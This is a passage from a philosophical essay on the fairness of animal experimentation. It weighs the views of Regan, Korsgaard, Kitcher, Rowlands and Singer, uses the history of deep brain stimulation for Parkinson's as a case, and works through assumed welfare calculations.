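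Regan gave two reasons for treating the boat differently from the laboratory. First, nobody forced the dog into danger, and it faces the same risk of drowning as the people, whereas researchers impose on animals a risk they would not otherwise run. Second, when everyone is already in danger, Regan compared the harm to each individual separately. He thought a dog loses less by dying than a person does, so the dog's claim to stay is weaker than each person's. Under this comparison, numbers made no difference. He would throw out a million dogs to save the four people, and he would throw out a million people to save one dog if death were a smaller loss to each of them than to the dog.

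Regan, like Carroll in 1875, rejects adding up the pains of different individuals. In the case of an overcrowded lifeboat, this rule leads him to agree with Huxley, who would have sacrificed any number of dogs to save one person.

Singer replied by imagining a virus that kills both dogs and people. Scientists can save the others only by doing fatal experiments on some of those infected. The dogs and the people are in equal danger and nobody forced them into it, so the reasoning from the lifeboat seems to allow the experiment on a dog. Since the number of animals doesn't matter in that reasoning, it would also allow the experiment on a million dogs rather than on a single person. A utilitarian would stop at some point, because the dogs' suffering would eventually outweigh one human death. Singer concluded that the abolitionist's theory could permit far more animal experiments than his own.

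He also reported the philosopher Dale Jamieson's argument that it doesn't matter how the dog came to be in danger. If we find animals or people drowning, we don't ask whether they fell in or someone pushed them before deciding whether to pull them out.

Singer and Jamieson do refute the claim that everything depends on who caused the danger. The claim is also hard to apply to mice bred to have a disease. Such a mouse never had a safe life for researchers to take it from, so it is odd to say they exposed it to a risk it would not otherwise have faced. The mouse could still have a complaint, just as a child could complain about being a servant even if his parents had him for that purpose.

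Regan's other phrase, that experiments treat the animal as "a mere resource", supports a better answer. The people in the lifeboat gain nothing from the dog itself, since they would be just as safe if it had never come aboard. Researchers who experiment on an infected dog do need the dog, because they couldn't get their results without it. It is consistent to say that we may remove an individual when there isn't room for everyone, but may not use an individual's body to save others. On that reading, Singer's virus experiment is also wrong, so Regan can keep both the ban on experiments and his view that the dog may be thrown overboard.

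One problem with this repair is that the dog dies either way, and it can't know or care whether it died as a burden or as a tool. A person who discovers that others have used her suffers an insult as well as an injury, while a dog suffers only the injury. Regan could fairly reply that a baby doesn't feel the insult either, and we still refuse to use babies. But that reply again relies on the comparison with babies, and Regan's case depends much more on that comparison than on the lifeboat.

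Critics also object that throwing out the dog contradicts Regan's belief that all subjects-of-a-life have equal inherent worth. Rem B. Edwards, in *Tom Regan's Seafaring Dog and (Un)Equal Inherent Worth*, argues that Regan abandons his principles over the dog and is right to do so. But individuals of equal worth can face unequal losses, and a doctor who treats a heart attack before a sprained wrist doesn't think the second patient is worth less. Regan's claim that even a million dogs should be thrown out to save one person is harder to accept. But anyone who thinks that enough dogs must eventually outweigh one person has to accept that numbers matter, and then the benefits of medical research count too.

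### Korsgaard and the claims we make for ourselves

To explain why animals have rights, Regan needed the idea of inherent value, which many philosophers find mysterious. In *Medical Research on Animals and the Question of Moral Standing*, Korsgaard tries to reach a similar conclusion from the fact that we already demand that others respect our interests.

She adapts the ethics of Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, who held that we must treat rational beings as ends in themselves and never merely as means. Kant himself thought animals were mere means. He did forbid painful experiments done only out of curiosity, or where another method would work, as the philosopher Samuel Camenzind (2021) explains in *Kantian Ethics and the Animal Turn*. But Kant thought cruelty to animals violates a duty to ourselves, not to the animals, because it weakens a sympathy that helps us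 behave morally.

Korsgaard argues that when I take medicine for a headache, I treat my relief as worth having and expect other people not to take the bottle away. I think they should respect my relief because it is good for me, not because it is good for the universe. So I am claiming that what is good for a creature matters because it is good for that creature. Things can be good or bad for a mouse too, so I can't consistently make this claim for myself and deny it to the mouse. She concludes that the mouse is an end in itself, and that nobody may sacrifice its good just to promote somebody else's.

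A follower of Kant will say that I have a claim on others only if I can respect their claims in return. That seems wrong about pain, and Korsgaard has the better argument here. A patient who begs for morphine is telling the nurse how much it hurts, and her claim is no weaker if she is delirious and couldn't keep a promise.

Korsgaard's last step is less secure. If a mouse's pain matters because it matters to the mouse, we have to take it into account, but it doesn't follow that we may never cause it for a good enough reason. To rule out such reasons, Korsgaard doubts that we can add harms across individuals. My pain is bad for me and yours is bad for you, but the two together aren't worse for anyone. If she is right, the relief of many patients can't be added up to outweigh the mouse's suffering. But then it is also hard to explain why a doctor with one dose of a drug that could cure either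 five people or one should cure the five. Most people are sure the doctor should, which gives them some reason to doubt Korsgaard's view.

### Kitcher and the dogs who could not consent

In 1921 Frederick Banting and Charles Best kept a dog alive for ten weeks after removing its pancreas by giving it the substance now called insulin. At least ten more dogs died in their later experiments. The philosopher Philip Kitcher begins *Experimental Animals* (2015) with this case because the benefits so clearly outweigh the harms. The research killed a few dogs and saved millions of diabetics, including some animals.

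Kitcher believes we should make ethical decisions through a conversation in which everyone affected has a voice and the best available information, and looks for an outcome that all can live with. Animals can't take part, but neither can babies or future generations, and we appoint others to speak for those groups. He would therefore put fewer researchers and many open-minded outsiders on the committees that review experiments. Patients with the disease being studied would have strong representation, and so would the animals, through experts on the species and on pain.

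Kitcher would also ask whether the animals could have a decent life before the experiment. He warns against comparing a laboratory mouse with an imaginary happy mouse in a meadow. Wild mice die at a rate of about 45% a month, so fewer than eight in ten thousand survive a year. He suggests that committees consider giving each mouse a year of comfortable life, with company and enough to do, followed by an experiment with good pain relief and a managed death. This might address the complaint that experiments distort the animals' lives, though not every study could wait that long.

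None of this supplies the missing consent, as Kitcher admits. People who speak for a baby can imagine that it would agree because other people agree to similar things, but we have no such basis for a mouse. Korsgaard uses a related test in a passage quoted on Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship. She thinks animals might plausibly accept some uses, such as giving wool, if they lived well, but she does not find it plausible that any animal would agree to be tortured for scientific information.

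Animals cannot consider an offer, so this imagined consent is a judgement about whether taking part is good for the animal. It is still useful because it distinguishes experiments that official statistics group together. Researchers at one American centre tested how capuchin monkeys reacted when a neighbour got different food. A monkey living in a good colony might lose nothing by taking part in such a test, but a monkey given a brain disease loses nearly everything and would not plausibly consent.

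Kitcher proposes that people volunteer too. He would be glad for researchers to use his body if he became severely demented, provided they controlled the pain. If enough people made the same offer, humans and animals would share the burden, and our willingness to end our lives this way would show that such an ending can be worthwhile. He has a personal reason for this. His mother developed diabetes the year after the experiments on the dogs and survived until insulin reached Britain, so he owes his life to those dogs.

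Volunteering would make the trade fairer in one respect, because a defender who has offered her own body can't easily be accused of leaving all the sacrifice to others. But she can't consent for the mouse, just as a monk who finds silence and poverty worthwhile isn't entitled to lock anyone else in the monastery. Far more animals than people would also still be used, since European laboratories alone use millions of animals a year. Kitcher himself admits that the scheme may look like a romantic fantasy.

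### Choosing the rules without knowing your species

The philosopher John Rawls asked what rules people would choose for their society if they didn't know whether they were rich or poor, talented or not. He called this the "veil of ignorance" and thought it would make the choice fair, since nobody could tilt the rules in their own favour. Rawls did not extend the test to animals, but the philosopher Mark Rowlands does. In his version, the people choosing don't know whether they will be human, and he thinks they would give animals rights.

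Rowlands relies on the idea that people shouldn't profit from advantages they did nothing to earn, such as having a rich father or being born human. *Is there a Rawlsian Argument for Animal Rights?* replies that Rawls never accepted this idea in Rowlands's form, so the argument is only superficially Rawlsian. That may be right about Rawls, but it doesn't settle whether the test is a good one. Rowlands also argues in *Animal Rights* that the test has the advantage of not needing Regan's inherent value, which he considers mysterious and unnecessary.

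The test's recommendation depends on how the choosers treat risk. In the invented experiment, 1,000 mice suffer to spare 10,000 people. A chooser who thinks she is equally likely to be any of the 11,000 has a one in eleven chance of suffering if the experiment goes ahead, and a ten in eleven chance if it doesn't. Like a utilitarian, she will therefore allow it, but she would refuse if the numbers were reversed.

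Rawls thought the choosers should ignore the odds and make the worst position as good as possible. In the invented case the worst position is a month of pain either way, so his rule gives no answer. In a real case the answer depends on whose life is worst. If a monkey with a deliberately damaged brain has the worst life, the choosers will forbid the experiment however many patients it would help, but if a child dying of an untreated disease does, they will allow it however many animals it takes.

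Rowlands's test is therefore a poor way to decide between fairness and total benefit, but it is better at exposing excuses. Hardly anyone would say that a mouse's agony doesn't matter if he might wake up as the mouse, and the choosers would surely forbid causing severe pain for trivial gains.

### Duties, veterinary gains and future patients

Some defenders of animal research reject the charge of unfairness because animals make no claims and owe no duties. The Compost Collective's *Animal Ethics and Animal Experimentation* (2025) describes the theory behind this view, in which morality is an agreement to follow shared rules and therefore only those who can join the agreement have rights. Nobis quotes a spokesman for businesses that use animals, who said chickens could have rights when they could vote and pay taxes.

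Animals don't vote or pay taxes, but neither do babies, and we can still treat babies unfairly. When Lynch and Singer exchanged letters about whether rights are uniquely human, Singer accepted that only humans have the concept of rights, but asked why they should apply it only to humans. Even an animal without rights might have a fair complaint. Nobis points out that even philosophers who defend experiments, such as Carl Cohen, agree that we have obligations to animals. Reciprocity is a good reason to share a profit only with those who helped make it, but a bad reason to poison a mouse that had no part in making it.

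Another defence is that some research helps animals, which is true and weakens the complaint that animals never share the gain. Veterinary medicine has improved through animal experiments, and a good deal of European research centres on animals, often farmed fish. The Belmont commissioners also found it easier to accept research on a vulnerable group when it concerns that group's own condition. But when salmon die testing a vaccine, the vaccine protects other salmon, and if those are farmed for food, much of the benefit goes to the farmer. This defence also applies only to research that helps animals, so it can't justify giving monkeys a human disease to cure humans.

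The best reply to the charge of unfairness is that a ban on animal research would be unfair to future patients. They didn't agree to it and can't vote on it, and some would die of diseases that research might have cured. Kitcher adds that doing nothing doesn't free us from responsibility, because it is also a choice about who suffers.

Critics of animal experiments can compare a ban to the law against taking kidneys from unwilling people. Some patients die because of that law, but few people call it unfair to them. Their disease harms them, whereas taking a kidney would harm the donor. The comparison works if a mouse has the same sort of right as the donor. If it doesn't, future patients have a real complaint against a ban, so the dispute returns to what a mouse is owed. Pointing to those patients still defeats one careless version of the fairness objection, which treats animals as the only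 party that never consented. Both sides should be able to imagine justifying their position to those who would suffer under it, whether a sick child or a dog in an experiment.

### Keeping absolute protection for humans

Many people would not allow a harmful experiment on an unwilling person, whatever the benefit, but would allow one on animals if the benefit were large enough. The philosopher Robert Nozick described a position like this as utilitarianism for animals and Kantianism for people. It can be called selfish because humans decided that they would get both complete protection and the medicines.

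Korsgaard is too quick to call the combination "simply inconsistent", because a rule can treat two groups differently without contradicting itself if there is a relevant difference between them. A hospital, for example, may require consent from adults but not from babies. But it is hard to find a relevant difference between humans and other animals. Basing absolute protection on the ability to reason, make promises or give consent would exclude babies and some disabled people, while basing it on the ability to suffer would include mice.

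Ferdowsian and colleagues go further and say that only bias and fear of death and disease can explain why we consistently put humans first. That is a claim about motives, and they have not shown that it is true of everyone. Someone may honestly believe that all humans share a special dignity. If she is wrong, she has made a mistake about ethics but has not necessarily acted selfishly. She becomes selfish if she notices that her reason for putting humans first doesn't cover babies, switches to another reason that happens to protect the same people, and never asks why she is so sure that humans should come first.

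So the charge succeeds against anyone who gives humans absolute protection only because humans benefit from it. If someone thinks that membership of our species is itself the reason, we need to know whether that loyalty is defensible before the charge can succeed. The same charge applies to people who would protect dogs but not mice. Britain gives cats, dogs and horses extra protection, probably more because we are fond of them than because they suffer more.

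### Condemning the research and taking the medicine

Opponents of animal experiments also face the charge, since most of them take medicines when they are ill. Regan, in *The Philosophy of Animal Rights* (2025), wrote that nobody has a right to benefit from violating another's rights. Taken literally, this would forbid diabetics to use insulin. It would also forbid anyone to use what doctors learned from poor patients on public wards, but hardly anyone thinks a modern patient wrongs those people by accepting an operation.

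Regan's sentence is more plausible if it means that we may not violate rights to get a benefit, or demand that others do so for us. The diabetic does neither. Bacteria now make her insulin, so it no longer comes from the bodies of cattle and pigs. Gratitude for past research doesn't commit her to supporting more of it either. As Nobis says, the fact that a practice produced some benefit doesn't show that it was right or that we should continue it.

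A new drug is a harder case for a patient who objects to animal testing, because her money helps pay for the next round of tests. But where the law requires animal tests, she can't buy an equivalent that was never tested on animals, and asking her to die for her opinions demands far more than we ask of people who object to other common practices. A critic of sweatshops may wear the only coat he can afford. We would expect him to buy an ethically made one if he could, and we can expect her to choose an equally effective drug developed without animals if one is available.

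The charge of selfishness is stronger when we consider who would lose from a ban on animal research. A healthy, middle-aged opponent would keep every treatment that research has already produced, while people not yet born might lose the treatments it would have produced next. This doesn't prove that the ban is wrong, since the same argument could be made against any generation that ended an unjust practice after benefiting from it. But she should be willing to accept the ban even while she or her child has a disease for which animal research is the best hope. If she would rather it started after their treatment was ready, she is asking strangers to make a sacrifice that she refuses to make, and the word "selfish" fits her.

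## Weighing the harm against the medical gain

People who believe that no benefit can override an animal's rights will reject harmful experiments whatever patients gain, but everyone else has to compare that gain with what the animals lose. Utilitarians think this comparison can show that an experimenter is not being selfish at all. If every creature's interests count equally, and a few animals suffer so that many patients recover, the experiment does more good than harm. The result would be the same if the patients were elephants, so the experimenter is not favouring humans.

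For utilitarians, an experiment that does more good than harm can still be wrong, because they want the best achievable balance of good over harm. If researchers could develop a drug by hurting ten mice, they should not hurt a thousand, even if the drug will help a million people. Utilitarians also require experimenters to count the animals' interests in full.

### Singer on pain and killing

In *All Animals Are Equal*, Peter Singer (1986) treats "all people are equal" as a rule that we should give the same weight to everyone's similar interests. As a description it would be false, because some people are cleverer, stronger or kinder than others. He takes the rule from Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, whose formula was "Each to count for one and none for more than one." If a clever person's toothache matters no more than a dull person's, Singer sees no reason why it should matter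 more than an equal pain in a dog.

The rule covers any creature that can suffer or enjoy itself, because only such creatures have interests. A mouse, unlike a stone, has an interest in not being tormented. Singer calls people speciesist if they let their own species' interests override the greater interests of another species. By that definition, harming a few monkeys to cure many people need not be speciesist, since the patients may have more at stake.

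Equal consideration can still lead to different treatment. A pig can't use a vote, so it loses nothing by not having one. Singer thinks death may also harm humans and animals differently. Most people know that they exist over time and have plans for the future, and killing them destroys those plans. An animal without such plans may lose less by dying, but its pain can be as bad as ours. He therefore regards the suffering we inflict on animals as clearer evidence of speciesism than our willingness to kill them.

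In *Animal Liberation*, Peter Singer found it hard to explain why, if someone painlessly kills an animal and breeds another that lives just as pleasantly, the new life does not make up for the loss. The argument that it does is called the replaceability argument. Laboratories replace their mice all the time, so a utilitarian who accepts this argument could count every minute of a mouse's pain but give its painless death no weight.

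Carroll reached much the same conclusion in 1875 with a shorter argument. If killing an animal infringed its rights, he argued, we could not light a candle on a summer evening in case a moth flew into it. This example is a good reason to doubt that a moth's death matters much, but not that a monkey's does. Singer's reasoning can distinguish the two, because a monkey is much more likely than a moth to have some sense of its own future. Other utilitarians would say that death is a loss even to a creature without that sense, because it misses years it would have enjoyed.

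### Singer meets Tipu Aziz

In his essay, Singer complained that people liked to ask opponents of vivisection whether they would let thousands die to spare a single animal, a question he called purely hypothetical. In 2006, a surgeon presented him with a real case that was fairly similar.

Tipu Aziz, an Oxford neurosurgeon, treated Parkinson's disease, in which brain cells that produce the chemical dopamine gradually die and patients shake, stiffen and find it hard to start moving. He met Singer in a BBC documentary, *Monkeys, Rats and Me*, broadcast that November while protesters were trying to stop Oxford from building a new animal laboratory. Animal People's *Animal Liberation author Peter Singer ires activists by calling some animal testing "justifiable"* (2006) printed the exchange. Aziz said that part of his work had involved giving monkeys the symptoms of Parkinson's. He said the resulting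 treatment had helped 40,000 people, and he guessed that laboratories worldwide had used only about 100 monkeys at the time.

Singer replied that "clearly I would have to agree that was a justifiable experiment". He told Aziz not to reproach himself, provided there was no other way to make the same discovery, and deferred to him as the expert on that point.

A Sunday newspaper reported that Singer, whom it called the father of animal activism, backed monkey testing. Aziz said the exchange showed that opponents of the Oxford laboratory had no case. Their leader, Mel Broughton, flatly denied this. Tom Regan, who held that no benefit could justify violating an animal's rights, said Singer's opinion was news only because people wrongly called Singer the father of the animal rights movement.

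Singer denied that he had changed his mind, since he had never said that all animal experiments were wrong. He also became more cautious about Aziz's experiments. He told the journalist Greg Neale that an experiment on a few animals could be justifiable if it cured a disease affecting tens of thousands of people, but that he had not studied Aziz's work enough to say whether it qualified (Neale, 2006, *Peter Singer*). He still opposed animal research as a general practice because it did not give animals' interests equal consideration. He wanted the money for new animal laboratories to go to methods that harm no animals and to clinical research with consenting patients. He also asked whether Aziz would do the same experiments on humans at a similar mental level.

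A person can consistently approve of one animal experiment and oppose the practice of animal experimentation, just as a surgeon can think a particular amputation was right and still object to a hospital that amputates too readily. Frankie Trull, who ran an American foundation that supports animal research, told Inside Higher Ed that many of Singer's admirers had "never understood what he was saying".

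Gary Francione, a Rutgers University law professor who wants to abolish all use of animals, understood Peter Singer's position and was furious. In *Peter Singer Supports Vivisection*, published by Abolitionist Approach, he reported 64 emails from astonished campaigners and asked why they were surprised. Francione wrote that Singer objects to how we treat animals but not to our using them, so his theory turns animal rights into a debate about how much suffering is too much. He argued that nobody would call it "purist" to reject humane rape, so he saw no reason to accept humane vivisection. He added that Singer's reasoning would also allow experiments on severely mentally disabled people, and compared this to the views of Nazi doctors.

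The comparison to Nazi doctors is unfair, because those doctors gave their victims' suffering no weight and Singer would count all of it. But Francione is right that under Singer's theory, a large enough benefit to others could justify hurting anyone, and most people want firmer protection than that for themselves. Francione was less careful with the facts when he wrote of killing 100 monkeys to "save" 40,000 humans. Aziz had said only that the patients were better, and the treatment relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's but does not cure it.

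### Where the treatment came from

The treatment is deep brain stimulation. Surgeons place an electrode deep in the brain and connect it under the skin to a battery in the chest, which sends rapid electrical pulses. For Parkinson's, the usual target is the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure that helps control movement. *Alim-Louis Benabid and Mahlon DeLong win the 2014 Lasker...* (Jackson, 2014) and *Non-Human Primate* (Benazzouz, Gross and Bioulac, 2016) together cover most of the history.

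| Date | What researchers learned | Who they learned it from |
|---|---|---|
| 1927 | Damage near the subthalamic nucleus can cause wild involuntary movements | A patient |
| 1950s and 1960s | Destroying a small part of the thalamus, another structure deep in the brain, can relieve tremor | Patients |
| Early 1980s | MPTP, a contaminant in a synthetic heroin, causes the symptoms of Parkinson's | Drug users, then monkeys |
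| Late 1980s | Rapid stimulation of the thalamus stops tremor and can be switched off | Patients |
| 1990 and 1991 | Destroying the subthalamic nucleus relieves Parkinson's symptoms | Monkeys given MPTP |
| 1991 to 1993 | Rapid stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus relieves stiffness and slowness | Monkeys given MPTP |
| 1993 | The same stimulation works in people | A patient |

The French surgeon Alim-Louis Benabid found the effect of rapid stimulation by accident. He was testing electrical frequencies in a patient's brain before an operation when the patient's tremor stopped. Benabid thought he had caused a muscle contraction and apologised. The patient said it was rather nice, and they tried again.

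Brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease came from work with patients, but the evidence for targeting the subthalamic nucleus came mainly from monkeys. *Acute and long-term effects of subthalamic nucleus stimulation in Parkinson's disease* (Benabid, Pollak and colleagues, 1994) describes the monkey results and then the team's decision to try the same thing in patients. Campaigners and scientists have both overstated their case. HuffPost UK's *Flagship Monkey Research 'Success Story' Owes Everything to Human - Not Monkey - Investigations* quotes a critic's statement that the treatment arguably "owes nothing" to monkeys, and his scientific opponents' reply that stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus "owes everything" to them.

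It is harder to say whether researchers could have done without the monkeys. Pereira and Aziz, in *Parkinson's disease and primate research*, maintain that deep brain stimulation "required validation in primates" before doctors could use it. Surgeons had good reason to fear the subthalamic nucleus, since bleeding there could leave a patient's limbs flailing, and Benabid recalled that they thought of it as a forbidden place. Jarrod Bailey, a geneticist who campaigns against animal experiments, argued that doctors had seen most of the relevant effects in people since the 1950s and could have followed them up directly. Desmoulin-Canselier and Moutaud (2019), in *Animal Models and Animal Experimentation in the Development of Deep Brain Stimulation*, report the reply by Benabid and two colleagues, who said that Bailey had confused stimulating tissue with destroying it, and the subthalamic nucleus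 with its neighbours. They also said that no surgeon would have dared to operate there without the animal work.

Three facts support Bailey more than his opponents allow. Benabid was willing to try stimulation in a patient because it can be switched off. Doctors also used deep brain stimulation on people before animals for several other conditions, including essential tremor and obsessive-compulsive disorder. Finally, surgeons had a second target, the globus pallidus, which they had operated on in the 1950s. The Finnish surgeon Lauri Laitinen revived that operation in 1992 with striking results, and shortly after Benabid's first subthalamic implant, another team reported that stimulating the globus pallidus improved tremor and stiffness. European regulators had approved stimulation of both targets by 1998.

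So patients would probably have had some form of the treatment without the experiments on monkeys with Parkinson's symptoms, though perhaps later and at greater risk to the first volunteers. Singer's condition that there was "no other way" is therefore doubtful if it means no other way of finding out, but more plausible if it means no other way that cautious surgeons would have accepted in 1993.

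Nearly everyone who has written this history has a stake in it. Abdelhamid Benazzouz led the Bordeaux experiments that he calls decisive. Menache and Beuter (2016) argue in *Lessons from the Analysis of Non-human Primates...* that the basic ideas came from patients in the 1960s, and Menache's employer campaigns against animal experiments. Pereira and Green's (2025) obituary, *Aziz, Tipu Zahed (1956 - 2024)*, credits Aziz as the first to destroy the subthalamic nucleus in primates, although an American team had published that experiment a year before he did.

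Both of Aziz's numbers are also uncertain. His figure of 100 monkeys was a guess, and may leave out the healthy monkeys that the American neurologist Mahlon DeLong had studied for years to map the circuits involved in movement. The number of people who had received deep brain stimulation had grown to more than 170,000 by 2023, according to *Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, but some of them had electrodes in other parts of the brain, and their treatment depended less on the monkey research.

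### Working the sum

Nobody has measured the monkeys' losses and the patients' gains in a common unit, so the figures that follow are assumptions. They show which facts affect the answer.

Suppose a welfare-year is the benefit of one year of healthy, contented life to the person or animal living it, and a wretched year counts as minus one. A monkey that has a wretched year instead of a good one loses two welfare-years. If we count its death as the loss of one more, 100 monkeys lose 300. Suppose also that the treatment gives each patient an extra 0.2 welfare-years per year for five years. Each patient then gains one welfare-year, so 40,000 patients gain 40,000, which is about 133 times what the monkeys lose.

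Aziz told Singer about a success, but researchers don't know in advance whether a programme will work, so a fair calculation has to include similar programmes that failed. If nineteen programmes failed for each success, and each programme used 100 monkeys in the same way, the total harm would be 6,000 and the ratio of benefit to harm would fall to about 6.7. The number nineteen is also an assumption, and estimating the real success rate requires evidence. With the other figures unchanged, the policy does more good than harm as long as at least one programme in every 133 succeeds.

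The table changes one or two assumptions at a time. A ratio below 1 means that the harm is greater than the gain.

| Assumption | Harm of one programme | Gain | Ratio for the success alone | Ratio with nineteen failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 300 | 40,000 | 133 | 6.7 |
| A monkey's welfare counts half as much as a person's | 150 | 40,000 | 267 | 13.3 |
| A monkey's death counts for nothing | 200 | 40,000 | 200 | 10 |
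| A monkey's death costs it nineteen good years | 2,100 | 40,000 | 19 | 0.95 |
| The research brought the treatment forward by one year | 300 | 4,000 | 13.3 | 0.67 |
| One year forward, and a monkey's welfare counts half | 150 | 4,000 | 26.7 | 1.3 |

The fourth row depends on what Singer and his critics think about killing. A monkey that dies young may miss nineteen good years. If we count that as a loss and include the failures, the harm slightly exceeds the gain. A defender can answer that the monkey would never have existed if the laboratory had not wanted it, so those years were never available to it. Parents could not justify killing their child this way, but a utilitarian who thinks animals are replaceable will say that a monkey is different.

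In the last two rows, doctors would have found the treatment without monkeys, but a year later. If 4,000 patients a year have the operation, a year's delay leaves about 4,000 people without it, and only the benefit to those people can be credited to the research on monkeys. With the failures included, the research would have to bring the treatment forward by at least eighteen months for the benefit to equal the harm. Later growth in the number of patients doesn't add to the benefit if the monkeys only saved time, because today's patients would have had the operation anyway. All 170,000 patients would count only if the monkeys were indispensable.

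### How much a monkey can suffer

Whether halving the weight of a monkey's welfare is the prejudice Singer attacks depends on the reason for halving it. If a monkey's worst suffering is half as intense as a person's, we can count it as half as much and still give equal weight to equal suffering. Halving it would be unfair if we thought the monkey suffered just as intensely and discounted its suffering because it was a monkey.

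A team led by the philosopher Bob Fischer at the research organisation Rethink Priorities has made the most thorough attempt to estimate such differences. Its *Welfare Range Estimates* defines a creature's welfare range as the difference between the best and worst states it can be in at any one time. The team assumed that welfare consists only of pleasant and unpleasant experiences and that equal amounts of welfare matter equally, whoever has them.

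Nobody can measure the intensity of an animal's pain directly, so the researchers started from theories of what pleasure and pain are for, such as helping an animal to learn or to choose between options. They listed traits that should go with those functions, such as the ability to drop a habit once it stops bringing a reward. They searched the scientific literature for more than 100 such traits in eleven farmed species, combined the results using several models, and lowered each figure to allow for the chance that the animal feels nothing. They also adjusted the figures for animals whose vision suggests that they experience more in each second than we do. In the table, 1 represents the human range.

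| Animal | Low estimate | Middle estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 |
| Chicken | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 |
| Carp | 0 | 0.089 | 0.568 |
| Salmon | 0 | 0.056 | 0.513 |

The middle figure for pigs means that a pig's best and worst experiences are about half as intense as ours. It doesn't mean that two pigs are worth one person, because a person also lives much longer. The estimates vary enormously. The lowest figure for pigs comes from a model based on neuron counts, and without that model the lowest figure would be 0.20.

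The team studied no monkeys or laboratory mice. If a monkey's range were like a pig's middle estimate, the Parkinson's calculation would come out close to the second row of the earlier table. Uncertainty about the monkey matters a great deal when the gain and the harm are nearly equal, but little when the gain is 133 times the harm at full weight, since a lower weight can only strengthen the case for the experiment.

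Fischer's *New Open Access Book* introduces *Weighing Animal Welfare*, the book that came out of the project. He still stands by the main result, that many farmed animals can probably have pains not much less intense than the worst human ones, but he calls the estimates a starting point. Anyone who thinks that friendship, achievement or knowledge makes a life better, apart from how it feels, will want to widen the gap between people and animals. Rethink Priorities replies that this should reduce the animals' figures by about two-thirds and not much more, because feelings matter a great deal on almost any view of welfare. The researchers also recorded each trait only as present or absent, which ignores differences of degree, and they find it implausible that bees ranked above salmon.

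*Capacity for Welfare Across Species* (Faria, 2024) reviews a book in which the philosopher Tatjana Višak argues that all creatures with welfare have the same capacity for it. She measures how well an animal is doing against the best life that such an animal could have, so a mouse with everything a mouse could want is doing as well as a person with everything a person could want. She adds that pleasure and pain evolved to guide each animal towards what is useful to it, and sees no reason why this should require intense feelings in one species and faint ones in another.

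Višak's argument from evolution doesn't show that other animals feel pain as strongly as we do. Smell is useful to both bloodhounds and people, but the bloodhound's is far more powerful, and pain might also differ in strength between species. Measuring welfare against an animal's own potential also has an odd result. Someone with ninety-nine deep wishes satisfied and one trivial wish unsatisfied would be better off if she lost the ninety-nine and had the trivial one satisfied, because she would then have everything she wanted. Still, a critic can object to discounting animals' pain without relying on Višak's theory. If we don't know that a mouse feels less than we do, we shouldn't assume it just to make our sums easier.

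### Adding up the harms of different individuals

All these sums add one patient's gain to another's, but Carroll allowed comparisons only between one individual and another. He imagined a man who sells adulterated bread and slightly harms the health of thousands of customers. If small harms added up, Carroll said, the man's crime would equal a murder, which he thought absurd.

Under the assumed figures, each monkey loses 3 and each patient gains 1, so Carroll's rule forbids the experiment whether it helps 40,000 patients or 40 million. If the implant instead improved each patient's life by 0.4 for ten years, each would gain 4, and the rule would permit the experiment even if scientists used a million monkeys to help one patient. Few people on either side of the argument could accept both results.

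Utilitarians can also answer the example of the bread. If a murder costs the victim forty good years, the same loss shared among 4,000 customers would take nearly four days of healthy life from each, which is not a tiny injury. If each customer lost only an hour, it would take about 350,000 customers to match the murder, and Carroll mentioned only thousands. Carroll also mixes up harm with guilt. We think worse of a murderer partly because he meant to kill someone, whereas the baker meant to save money on flour.

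We also accept some deaths for the sake of small benefits. People drive to the chemist for headache tablets, and across a whole country some of those journeys must end in a fatal accident. If no number of headaches could outweigh a death, we ought to ban such journeys. An opponent can reply that drivers accept a small risk to themselves, while a laboratory chooses particular monkeys and harms them for certain. That is a real difference, but it concerns who bears the harm and whether they agreed to it, so it gives us no reason to think that harms can't be added.

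Some philosophers take a middle position and add up smaller harms to outweigh a greater one only when they are fairly close to it in seriousness. On this view, preventing any number of mild headaches could not justify a monkey's agony, but relieving years of Parkinson's in many people might. This fits most people's reactions better than either extreme. The view's weakness is that, at some point, a slightly smaller benefit to each patient must stop counting altogether, even if there are millions of patients.

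### How a weighing becomes selfish

A researcher may add everything up correctly and still use figures that favour her own species, for example by discounting the animals' welfare without saying so. In the last two rows of the Parkinson's table, halving the weight of a monkey's welfare raises the ratio from 0.67 to 1.3 and turns a bad trade into a good one. The researcher has done nothing wrong if she has evidence that monkeys suffer half as much, but if she chose the figure because the experiment would otherwise not be justified, she is benefiting people by giving the monkeys less than she owes them. A discount is even easier to hide in the many official judgements that use words such as "moderate" and "acceptable" instead of numbers.

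Inflating the gain has the same effect. Giving the monkeys credit for all 40,000 patients assumes that nobody would have found the treatment without them, and writing that they "saved" those patients overstates a treatment that relieves symptoms. Critics can also cheat by understating the gain, for example by saying that a treatment owes nothing to animals when animal experiments supplied the evidence for its main target. That isn't selfish, since the critic gains nothing from it, but it is unfair to people with Parkinson's.

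Leaving out failed research is probably the easiest mistake to make innocently. Successful programmes win prizes and appear in documentaries, while an unsuccessful one may leave only a few little-read papers. Aziz had no duty to list other people's failures when he described his own work to Singer, and Singer was judging that work alone. The omission becomes selfish when people who approve or fund animal research could easily learn about the failures but choose not to.

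One useful precaution is to give the figures to someone who doesn't know which group is human. She sees that 2,000 individuals will lose 3 units each, that for each hundred of them there is a one in twenty chance that 4,000 others will gain 1 unit each, and that the first group may not feel as intensely as the second. If she rejects a trade that the committee approved, the committee should explain its decision. She can detect a bias towards humans in how the committee weighs the figures, but she can't tell whether somebody exaggerated the number of patients or whether there was another way to help them.

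## Checking that the gain is likely and needs animals

The Parkinson's calculation turned on how many similar programmes fail and on whether doctors could have found the treatment without monkeys. Cobbe raised both points in 1875. She rejected utilitarianism but was willing to argue on its terms. As Stone explains, she held that relieving human suffering could excuse an experiment only under three conditions:

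1. The experimenter is reasonably sure of achieving the relief.
2. Nobody could achieve it any other way.
3. The experimenter inflicts as little suffering as possible.

Cobbe doubted that vivisection ever met these conditions. She pictured the vivisector as anxious to relieve people he would never see, some not yet born, while ignoring the agony in front of him.

These conditions matter even to people who care little about animals, because putting humans first is a reason to hurt animals only when humans benefit. Suppose a researcher burns fifty rabbits to test an ointment that hospitals have already found useless. A believer in animal rights will object, and a utilitarian will too, since the experiment causes pain and helps nobody. Even Huxley could not have defended it. He also could not have defended burning the rabbits if a dish of human skin cells would have given the same answer, or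 withholding a painkiller that would not have spoiled the results.

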